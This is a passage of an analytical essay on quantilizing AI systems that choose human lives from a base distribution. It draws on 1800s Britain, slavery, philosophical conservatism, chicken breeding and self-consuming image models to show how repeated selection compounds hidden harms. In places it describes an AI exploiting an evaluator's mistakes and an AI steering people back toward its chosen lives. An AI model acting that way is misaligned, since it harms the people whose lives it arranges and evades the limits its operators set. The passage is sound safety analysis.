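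Some people in 1800 lived past 80, so an AI could select longer lives than these averages suggest, but it could not copy their luck. Suppose that every couple has six children, each with a 25% chance of dying before the age of five. About 18% of couples lose no children, so an AI that keeps the top tenth of couples could select only from this group. If these couples were just lucky, a young couple given the same house, income and diet would still lose one or two children on average. The averages for dukes are therefore a better guide to what the AI could deliver than the longest recorded lives.

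Before 1750, an evaluator that judged lives by wealth would have made things worse for small children. *Health inequality in Britain before 1750* (Kendall, Brown and colleagues, 2021) found that ducal children were at least as likely as other English children to die before five, although those who survived had a better chance of reaching 15. Kendall and colleagues mainly blame the use of wet nurses. A mother who doesn't breastfeed tends to conceive again sooner, and closely spaced births endanger the children. Some very rich women had as many as 20 pregnancies. Around 1750, after the physician William Cadogan recommended breastfeeding, it became fashionable among the rich, and deaths of young ducal children fell sharply.

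If this explanation is right, an AI in 1700 with an evaluator that scored children's survival could have found the remedy among ordinary lives, because poorer women already breastfed. The economist Angus Deaton instead credits new treatments that the rich got first, such as variolation, a deliberate infection with smallpox that usually caused a mild case. Hardly anyone in England had this treatment in 1700, so a base distribution fixed then would have helped little. Kendall and colleagues reply that better medicine should also have helped older ducal children, whose death rates did not fall around 1750.

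The underlying data are disputed. Parish records follow only families who stayed in their parish. *The Legacy of Longevity* (2020), based on records of 127,523 descendants of British aristocrats, rejects the claim that aristocrats lived no longer than other people until about 1800.

### Lives that no choice of q can reach

Most later improvements were not available to anyone in 1800. Selection can multiply a life's probability by at most 1/q, so a life with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever q is. The table uses rough guesses about British lives around 1800 to show how common various things could become after selection.

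| Feature of a life | Share in the base distribution | Largest share at q = 0.1 | Largest share at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up sugar grown by slaves | 3% | 30% | 100% |
| Vaccination against smallpox | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| A woman's career as a doctor, in disguise | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Vaccination against measles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The contraceptive pill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

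The third row is based on James Barry, who grew up as a girl, lived as a man from about the age of 20 and qualified as a doctor in Edinburgh in 1812. No British university gave women degrees until around 1880, so a woman who wanted to practise medicine openly had no life to copy. Strong selection could make lives like Barry's a thousand times as common, but they would still be very rare. It would also make the limit on the probability of every catastrophe a thousand times looser.

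The ceiling is less strict if the AI copies only the outline of a life. Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination against smallpox in the 1790s, was a country doctor with time for experiments. Somebody given only that outline might discover something new, instead of rediscovering the smallpox vaccine as they would if they had to match every detail. But the bound doesn't protect the parts of a life that the AI leaves open, as with the short records in earlier examples, so operators who want room for discoveries have to give up some of the guarantee.

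### Good lives that rested on slavery

Slavery is a different problem from missing vaccines, because most people in England in 1800 owned no slaves and the AI could have chosen their lives. But an evaluator that scores only how well a life goes for the person living it would not score those lives higher for that. A gentleman in Bath who owned a sugar estate in Jamaica had good food, a large house and plenty of leisure, and the record of his life might not mention the enslaved people who cut his cane.

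Suppose one person in 100 lives off the labor of ten slaves abroad, and all these owners' lives are in the top tenth. An ordinary town of 1,000 people has ten owners, who need 100 slaves. If the AI selects everyone's life in the town with q = 0.1, the town has 100 owners, who need 1,000 slaves. The 1/q bound holds, since owners are exactly ten times as common. Nobody in the town has a catastrophic life, and all the extra harm falls on the 900 additional slaves, whose lives the AI isn't arranging.

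Operators could select whole populations that include the slaves, but this helps only if the evaluator gives weight to their suffering. An evaluator trained on the opinions of English gentlemen might give it very little.

The definition of a catastrophe can contain the same moral error. In *Bury the Chains* (2005), Adam Hochschild estimates that well over three quarters of the people alive at the end of the eighteenth century lived in some form of bondage, including serfdom. If forced labour counts as a catastrophe, p was at least 0.75 worldwide, and the bound is uninformative unless the AI keeps more than three quarters of all lives. Operators who thought serfdom was normal would have calculated a much smaller p and could have promised in good faith that catastrophes would stay rare.

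People may be making comparable mistakes now. They slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten per person, and most are chickens. Many philosophers consider the way farms treat these animals a serious wrong, but life satisfaction surveys don't measure it.

Selection can hardly make a harm more common when nearly everyone already contributes to it. If 95% of people eat meat, even the worst evaluator can raise the share only to 100%. Reducing the harm is more difficult. Suppose the operators come to believe that eating meat is wrong. The AI could restrict itself to the 5% of people who don't eat it by setting q to 0.05, but it could then select for nothing else. To pick from the happiest tenth of them, it would need a q of 0.005, which raises the limit on other harms to 200 times their ordinary rate. Each moral correction leaves less selection for making lives better in other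 ways.

### How a quantilizer could stop moral progress

The philosopher William MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) against value lock-in, in which one set of values comes to govern the world for a very long time. He also argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and owed much to a few campaigners. One of the earliest was Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who lived in a cave near Philadelphia and refused to use anything made by slaves. Other Quakers expelled him for repeatedly disrupting their meetings.

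Lay's life would probably score badly with most evaluators. The 1/q bound limits how much more common a life can become, but it doesn't stop a life from disappearing. An AI in 1750 could have given everyone a more comfortable life and thereby removed the people who were going to end slavery. The same could happen to scientists who work long hours for little money.

Counting catastrophes when the AI made its choice would not reveal this loss. It would appear decades later, because nobody had abolished slavery or invented a vaccine. An evaluator that scored effects on other people could in principle give Lay credit, but in 1750 its designers would have had to know that he was right.

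### Would anyone go back?

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things already are. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask her whether decreasing it would be good. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she believes that the present value is the best one nearby. Few values can be best in this sense, so she should explain why the present one is.

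Their main example is human intelligence, but they also apply the test to lifespan. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried about the effects of much longer lives, but said it would not want to reverse the past century's 30-year rise in American life expectancy. A similar council in 1800 could have defended a life expectancy of 40 in the same way.

Operators who wanted to fix the base distribution at the lives of 2026 would presumably refuse to use those of 1950, let alone 1800, so they should explain why 2026 is the right place to stop. They could answer that nobody knows how safe other kinds of life would be, even if some might be better than present ones.

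Bostrom and Ord consider this argument from risk and reply that unknown consequences can also be better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. If much better forms of life are possible, people today may be equally unable to imagine them, and a base distribution of present lives would exclude them all.

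This is a good reply when people try out a change for reasons they understand. It is weaker when an AI searches a huge number of possible lives for the highest score, because the search also finds the evaluator's worst mistakes. Its surprises are more likely to resemble the sedated man alone in his flat than the invention of music. The reversal test is also less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one.

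Their second test is harder for the operators to answer. In their example, a chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people use a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears. Almost nobody would put it back to stop people from becoming more intelligent than before. So it seems the therapy would have been worth having even if the water had always been clean.

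Something similar could happen to an AI with a fixed base distribution. Suppose a new virus shortens the average life by five years, and scientists invent a treatment that slows ageing and adds five years. Even people who only want to preserve ordinary life would want the treatment. But no life in the base distribution includes it, so the AI can't give it to anyone. An AI whose base distribution ended in 2019 would have had the same difficulty with vaccines against covid-19. A fixed base distribution can fail even to keep life as good as it was. If the virus later died out, people with the treatment would live five years longer than people did before the virus, and hardly anyone would want it back to restore the old lifespan.

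The evaluator may also have a status quo bias if it learns from people's ratings. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60% of the customers with reliable power preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred what they had, and only 5.8% wanted the better service at a higher price. People in 1800 might likewise have preferred familiar lives when rating descriptions of them. An evaluator trained on their ratings could then have ranked a woman with a profession low, even if the base distribution had included her.

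### The conservative case

Some philosophers think that existing things deserve protection even when better ones could replace them. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends this kind of bias in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). According to Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Cohen thought that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty.

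The bias has limits. In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, which reprints Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) describes the bias as a bonus that existing things receive. If something is worth 10 and has a bonus of 3, a replacement worth 12 is not good enough, but one worth 14 is. On this view, a few comforts would not justify ending a valuable way of life from 1800, but saving a quarter of all children might.

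Cohen's argument seems to support staying close to ordinary life, but he wanted to protect particular things, and a quantilizer preserves only kinds of things. Suppose a woman has an old friend, a garden and a choir. The AI draws the life of someone else who had a friend, a garden and a choir, and moves her to another town to live it. Her new life is as ordinary as the old one and might score slightly higher, but she has lost her own friend, garden and choir, which are what Cohen wanted to protect. He would presumably prefer an AI that left her where she was and treated her arthritis with a drug invented last year, even though no life in the base distribution includes that drug.

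His view could also protect the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI should have replaced the thing worth 10 with the one worth 14 but chose the one worth 12. If the one worth 12 also gets a bonus of 3 once it exists, it counts as 15, and switching to the one worth 14 is no longer justified. Nebel raises a related problem using the example of All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen loved. If the college turned itself into a Christian rock label, among other changes, Cohen's principle would give some reason to keep it that way and none to restore the old college.

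The philosopher Samuel Scheffler bases conservatism on people's attachment to what they value. People can be attached to kinds of things as well as to particular things. Nebel suggests that they could reasonably regret losing the capacity for sexual pleasure even if they gained greater intellectual pleasures. This is a better argument for a base distribution of human lives, because it gives a reason to keep familiar kinds of life available, though not to forbid new ones.

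Attachment also matters less when the AI is choosing for a newborn. Quigley points out in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) that losing things we are attached to is painful, which is a reason to keep them. A baby born in 1800 had no attachment to a world without vaccines. Her parents might want her life to resemble theirs, but probably not in that respect. Scheffler argues in *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, a 2015 lecture at the University of Oxford, that a conservative disposition strongly supports concern for whether later generations flourish. Someone who values medicine as a tradition would presumably want medical discoveries to continue.

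### Being open to chance

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), the political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the wish for control over life. He argues that parents who design their children lose what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden". They stop regarding a child's talents as gifts and become responsible for every trait they chose or failed to choose. Sandel thinks designing children would also weaken solidarity, because people are more willing to share what they have when they know their success is partly luck.

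A quantilizer does leave something to chance, since its final choice is random. Two people who received different lives from the top tenth would know that neither had earned the difference. But Sandel would probably still object. One of his examples is a commercial sperm bank that accepts fewer than 5% of applicants and lets customers choose among them. This is much like quantilizing with q = 0.05, except that the customers choose and the applicants are not a random sample of men. Sandel considers it as troubling as the Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank that set out to collect donations from Nobel laureates. If selecting from the top twentieth of ordinary men is already too much control, an AI that selects from the top twentieth of ordinary lives seems worse, because it controls far more than a child's genes.

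Sandel does not object to healing, which he thinks lets people's natural abilities flourish. He would therefore have no reason to withhold a measles vaccine just because nobody in the base distribution had one. His argument counts against arranging people's lives at all, and gives little support to keeping medicine as it was in 1800.

Bostrom and Ord think Sandel may pass their reversal test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they have now. Operators of a quantilizer might find the test harder to pass. If they thought both more and less control by the AI would be bad, they would have to explain why their chosen amount was right.

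### Leaving people free to change

Operators could reply that people don't have to keep the lives the AI picks. The AI could offer a woman the life of a schoolteacher, help her start it, and leave her free to become an engineer instead. People would still invent things and change their minds, and a base distribution from 1800 would only make the AI's suggestions old-fashioned.

This answers much of the objection if the AI is one adviser among many, but it is less convincing if the AI controls jobs, housing and medicine, as in most of the examples so far. A woman in 1800 who wanted to be a doctor needed a university that would admit her, and a scientist with an idea for a vaccine needs a laboratory. If an AI allocates these things only in ways that match lives from 1800, permission to live differently is of little use. The AI would also have to accept departures from its plan, but an AI whose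 goal is to make a life match a description has a reason to steer people back toward that description.

This kind of freedom can also leave out the people who need it most. The gentleman in Bath could have given up his estate whenever he liked, but his slaves could not leave it.

In a firmer version, the AI would leave a random half of the population alone and pick lives for the other half from the top tenth. Every kind of life would then remain at least half as common as before, including those of campaigners and overworked scientists, and none would become more than 5.5 times as common. If scores follow a bell curve, the average improvement is about 0.88 standard deviations. An ordinary quantilizer with the same limit of 5.5 would pick from the top 18% of lives and improve the average by 1.45 standard deviations, so protecting unusual lives lowers the improvement by about 0.57.

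These figures assume that the untouched half can live as it would have without the AI, which is doubtful if all its neighbours' lives have changed. It would be hard to justify leaving people in slavery or extreme poverty because a lottery put them in that half, so the operators would probably want exceptions. If somebody in the untouched half invented a vaccine, the AI still could not include the vaccine in the lives it chose for the others until the operators updated the base distribution.

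## Renewing the base distribution: livestock selection and retrained models

Operators who want the AI to offer people new medicines and new kinds of work have to update its base distribution. The natural way to do this is to sample how people live now. But once the AI has been arranging lives for some time, many people in the new sample will be living lives it picked, so each update adds another round of selection to the earlier ones.

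### How quickly records go out of date

A base distribution would need updating even if the AI had never influenced anyone. In *The Fragility of Synthetic Populations Over Time*, Darsel, Côme and colleagues (2026) took a 1% sample of the 2013 census for the Paris region, which described each person by eight attributes such as age, type of job and number of cars. They compared it with the region's census for every year up to 2021. By 2021, the error in the sample's proportions for single attributes had grown 10.2-fold. The error of a generative model trained on the same sample grew only 1.19-fold, but it was larger to begin with.

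The old records still looked believable, since the share with an impossible combination, such as a married six-year-old, stayed about the same. Operators who checked only whether each life was realistic would therefore miss that the mix of lives was wrong, and the catastrophe rate p depends on that mix.

Darsel and colleagues also tried to update the old records. The best method gave more weight to kinds of people who had become more common, but it needed accurate current totals for all eight attributes, which are hard to get. The other methods helped only a little. Reweighting can't add a kind of life that no old record contains, so the operators eventually need new records.

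### Ten times ten times ten

Suppose the AI picks everyone's life from the top tenth, and the operators use the resulting lives as the next base distribution. In the second round, the AI picks from the top tenth of the top tenth, which is the top hundredth of the original lives. If it picks from the top fraction q each round, then by round t it is picking from the top q^t of the original lives, and the limit on risk has grown from 1/q to (1/q)^t times the original risk. With q = 0.1, the limit after three rounds is 1,000 times the original risk, so a hidden catastrophe that happens in one ordinary life in a thousand could happen in every life.

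If the AI copies lives perfectly and the evaluator doesn't change, three rounds at q = 0.1 have the same result as one round at q = 0.001. The operators can therefore get the result of that more dangerous setting without anyone deciding to use it. In every round, they could truthfully say that no life had become more than ten times as likely as it was among the people around them.

The operators could recount any harm they recognise before each round. The new p would include the effects of earlier rounds, so p/q would be a correct limit for the next one. They can't do this for hidden harms. If one life in a billion is like that of the sedated man alone in his flat, a single round at q = 0.1 leaves such lives extremely rare, but nine rounds could make everybody's life like his. Nine rounds would take more than two centuries if the operators renewed the base distribution once a generation,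 and nine years if they renewed it annually.

People also vary the lives they copy. A woman who receives a schoolteacher's life may start a theatre group that the original teacher never considered. If such variations restore the original spread of scores after every round, the average rises by 1.755 standard deviations each time, and after three rounds it is about 5.3 standard deviations above the original mean. Only about one original life in 14 million scored that high, so half the population would have lives with almost no precedent.

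The factor (1/q)^t limits how much more common something in the first base distribution can become, so it doesn't cover the new lives that were never in that distribution. Renewal can produce lives that a fixed base distribution can't, which is also why the guarantee no longer holds.

### Fifty years of selecting chickens

For decades, livestock breeders have renewed a base distribution by measuring their animals, breeding from the top-scoring fraction, and selecting again among the offspring.

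Researchers at the University of Alberta gave the same modern feed to a commercial strain of meat chicken from 2005 and two older strains, one that nobody had selectively bred since 1957 and one since 1978. After 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. The researchers estimated that as adults the 1957 birds would average 2.4 kg, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 kg, and the 2005 birds 7.1 kg, which is 11 standard deviations higher. If weights follow a bell curve, a flock of a billion billion 1957 birds would almost certainly not include one that heavy.

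Much of this change probably came from combining genes that chickens already had. An AI could likewise produce unprecedented lives by combining familiar parts, such as a surgeon's hours and a hermit's solitude.

A simple formula predicts how fast selection works. The gain per generation is the trait's heritability, meaning the share of the variation among animals that comes from their genes, times the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average. For growth in meat chickens, the heritability is about 0.4, so keeping the top tenth gives:

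0.4 × 1.755 = 0.70 standard deviations per generation

At that rate, a gain of 11 standard deviations takes 16 generations. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things their chicks don't inherit, such as luck or a good spot in the barn.

The same selection also changes traits that nobody is selecting. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) gives the formula for this change, which multiplies the strength of selection by the square roots of both traits' heritabilities and by the genetic correlation between them. Suppose leg strength has a heritability of 0.1 and a genetic correlation of −0.3 with growth. Each generation then loses about 0.11 standard deviations of leg strength, which a breeder could easily miss, but after 16 generations the loss is 1.7 standard deviations. If 2% of the original birds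 had legs too weak to walk properly, about 36% would by then.

### What the breeders didn't measure

Rauw and colleagues collected more than 100 references on the side effects of selection in chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows. In one comparison, 9.7% of a 1991 commercial strain of meat chickens died within 42 days, compared with 2.2% of a strain from 1957. Most of the later deaths in the commercial strain involved sudden death, fluid in the abdomen or leg problems. A disorder of leg-bone growth affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the 1957 strain. The two strains came from different original populations, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

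In another experiment, researchers bred one line of chickens for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. They could force-feed day-old chicks from the light line 150% more than the chicks chose to eat, but couldn't overfeed chicks from the heavy line, because those chicks already ate as much as their stomachs could hold. Breeding for weight seems to have damaged the part of the brain that makes a chicken feel full. A breeder who looked only at weight would have counted this as a success. Something similar could happen if an AI kept selecting people for high reported satisfaction, since people who don't notice when something is wrong may also report being satisfied.

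Rauw and colleagues attribute such side effects to the limited resources of an animal's body. If the animal uses more energy for growth, it has less for fighting infection or coping with stress, and traits outside the breeding goal probably lose resources first. This is much like Neth's example, in which maximising happiness used up everything that could have gone into beauty.

The evidence is strongest for chickens, which breeders selected intensely, over many short generations, and almost entirely for weight. It is mixed for dairy cows. In one experiment with only 20 cows, those bred for milk took 217 days to conceive again after calving, compared with 74 days for unselected cows. Another experiment, with 625 cows, found no significant difference. Cows have had fewer rounds of selection than chickens, and breeders considered more of their traits.

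Later reviews mostly agree that selection for production causes problems. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, report that it often harms animals' health, especially on intensive farms. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, a 2025 review, describes a conflict between growth and reproduction in meat chickens. Farmers restrict the feed of the parent birds, whose body fat has fallen by about half in 30 years. However, according to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026), rapid growth does not inevitably cause heart and circulatory failure.

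Breeders can also correct mistakes once they see them. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural education site, reports that dairy cows became less fertile while breeders selected for milk. From about 2000, breeders gave much more weight to health and reproduction. Correction can make animals less efficient, though. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018) estimates that a slower-growing chicken, bred for better welfare, needs 27% more feed energy to reach slaughter weight.

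A mild harm in one round can also worsen in the next. Slides published by EAAP, the European Federation of Animal Science, report that the genetic conflict between growth and reproduction in pigs intensified after breeders began to select with DNA data. Operators who found only a weak link between high scores and some hidden harm therefore couldn't assume it would stay weak.

### Where people differ from chickens

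Weight was a good measure of what breeders wanted, and the birds suffered the harm, such as weak legs. The AI's operators want the people themselves to have good lives, so they have more reason to look for harm and fix it. Unlike chickens, people can also complain about their lives.

The AI copies things like jobs, homes and daily routines rather than genes, so the equivalent of heritability is the fraction of a life's above-average score that carries over to the copy. If that is also 0.4, someone who receives a life from the top tenth gains 0.70 standard deviations instead of 1.755. But the limit on hidden harm still rises tenfold each round, because the harmful part of a life may be the part that the AI copies well.

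The AI could also select much faster than breeders, who must wait for animals to grow up. If it copied careers or daily routines instead of whole lives, it could select again every few months. But people can sometimes return to an older way of living within a few years, as long as somebody remembers it.

### Image generators that learn from their own best pictures

Generative models can go through a similar process without anyone planning it. Image generators often show a user four versions of a picture, and the user picks one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures end up in datasets for training later models.

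*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analysed this loop. In it, a model generates K pictures and a person picks one. Pictures with a higher reward, meaning those people like more, are more likely to be picked. The next model learns to produce pictures like the chosen ones. One round can make a picture at most K times as likely, so K has the same role as 1/q.

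Ferbach and colleagues proved that if each new model is trained only on the pictures people picked, and not on the reward itself, the average reward keeps rising, and it rises faster when rewards vary more. Eventually, every picture has the highest reward of any the first model could produce. The proof assumes that each model learns its training data perfectly and that people's tastes don't change. Under those assumptions, repeating a mild selection many times leads to the same result as maximising reward within the original range.

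They also retrained a model on small photographs from ten classes, using an image classifier in place of human taste. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the model produced almost nothing but airplanes within ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. This reward was not meant to favour any class, but the classes' shares of the output still grew more unequal, presumably because some classes were easier to recognise. An evaluator of lives that gave higher scores to easily judged lives, such as those of salaried office workers, could gradually remove fishermen and smallholders from the base distribution in the same way.

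Adding two real pictures to the training data for every chosen one kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

Ferbach and colleagues' proof for such mixtures also works for lives. Suppose that a share s of each new base distribution consists of lives the AI selected, and the rest comes from the original base distribution. If no life in the current base is more than M times as common as it was originally, selection can raise this factor to at most M/q. After mixing, the factor is at most (1 − s) + s × M/q. It never goes above M if

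M = (1 − s)/(1 − s/q),

which works only when s is smaller than q. If q is 0.1 and 5% of each new base consists of selected lives, no life in the base ever becomes more than 1.9 times as common as it was originally. The AI's picks come from the top tenth of this base, so no life becomes more than 19 times as likely there, however many rounds there are. If selected lives make up 10% of the base or more, the proof gives no permanent limit.

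Later papers drop some of the favourable assumptions. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), some of the people choosing pictures try to mislead the model, and adding a limited amount of real data isn't enough to stop them. An employer who pressured workers to say they were happy could have the same effect on a base distribution of lives.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows people's tastes to change as they see the pictures a model produces. Tastes can then drift, and the pictures can become less varied. The paper proposes an algorithm to choose which reference data to mix in and how much of it to use. This problem could be worse for lives than for pictures. People who grew up with lives chosen by the AI might rate those lives highly because they were familiar, much as the Californian electricity customers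 preferred the service they already had. An evaluator trained on their ratings would then give high scores to the kinds of lives it had already selected.

### Rules for renewal

The operators could renew the base distribution using only lives the AI had not selected. Alternatively, they could include selected lives but cap total selection over time, or add only a small share of selected lives in each round.

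The table compares these rules on one kind of life, which has a hidden harm. One ordinary person in a thousand lives this way, and the evaluator ranks this kind of life above every other. Each percentage is the share of the AI's picks that are of this kind. In every row except the last, q is 0.1.

| Source of the new base distribution | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected lives only | 1% | 100% | 100% |
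| Half selected, half original | 1% | 28% | 100% |
| 5% selected, 95% original | 1% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Only people outside the AI's selection | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Selected lives only, with a total limit of 100× over ten rounds (q = 0.63) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 10% |

A mixture of half selected and half original lives only delays the worst result by one round. To prevent that result, the selected share has to be smaller than q.

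Capping total selection forces the operators to ration improvement. A total limit of 100 allows two rounds at q = 0.1, after which the AI can only copy. If the operators spread the limit over ten rounds, they have to keep 63% of lives each time, and each round raises the average score by only about 0.6 standard deviations, even if the scores regain their full spread between rounds. Whoever sets the cap also decides how much selection later generations may use. The cap, like any limit that refers to the first base distribution, doesn't cover lives that were never in it.

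Renewing slowly keeps the risk low for as long as the operators like, but the base distribution goes out of date. If 95% of it always comes from the original lives, vaccines and new kinds of work stay rare in it. The operators could instead replace the whole base once every 30 years. Over 90 years, the limit at q = 0.1 would then be 1,000, compared with 10^90 for annual renewal, but somebody might wait 30 years for a new treatment. The wait does give slow harms time to appear, whereas a routine that ruins people's health after 20 years looks fine under annual renewal.

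Renewing only from people outside the AI's selection seems the best of these rules, because it lets in new things without compounding the AI's selection. Similarly, poultry researchers could measure how much commercial chickens had changed only because somebody had kept the old flocks out of the breeding programme. This outside group could be much smaller than the random half considered earlier. If it contained 5% of people, the average improvement across the whole population would fall only from 1.755 to 1.67 standard deviations, though those people would bear most of the loss. Letting people volunteer would be kinder than a lottery, but volunteers might be richer or healthier than everyone else, and the base distribution would then misrepresent ordinary life.

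New inventions would enter the base once people outside the AI's selection used them. A vaccine could spread to those people quickly, even if its inventor was living a life the AI had picked. But a new kind of job that existed only because the AI organised it might never reach them.

These people would also copy some of what they saw among friends and neighbours whose lives the AI had chosen. A young man who had refused the AI's advice to become a teacher might still become one because all his friends had followed the same advice. If people outside the selection copied 5% of their lives from the AI's picks in each round, the result would be much like the 5% mixture in the table, and the risk would stay low. If they copied more than 10%, the limit could start compounding again at q = 0.1, even though the AI had never selected any of their lives. The operators would therefore have to measure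 how much of their lives these people copy, and keep q well above that share.
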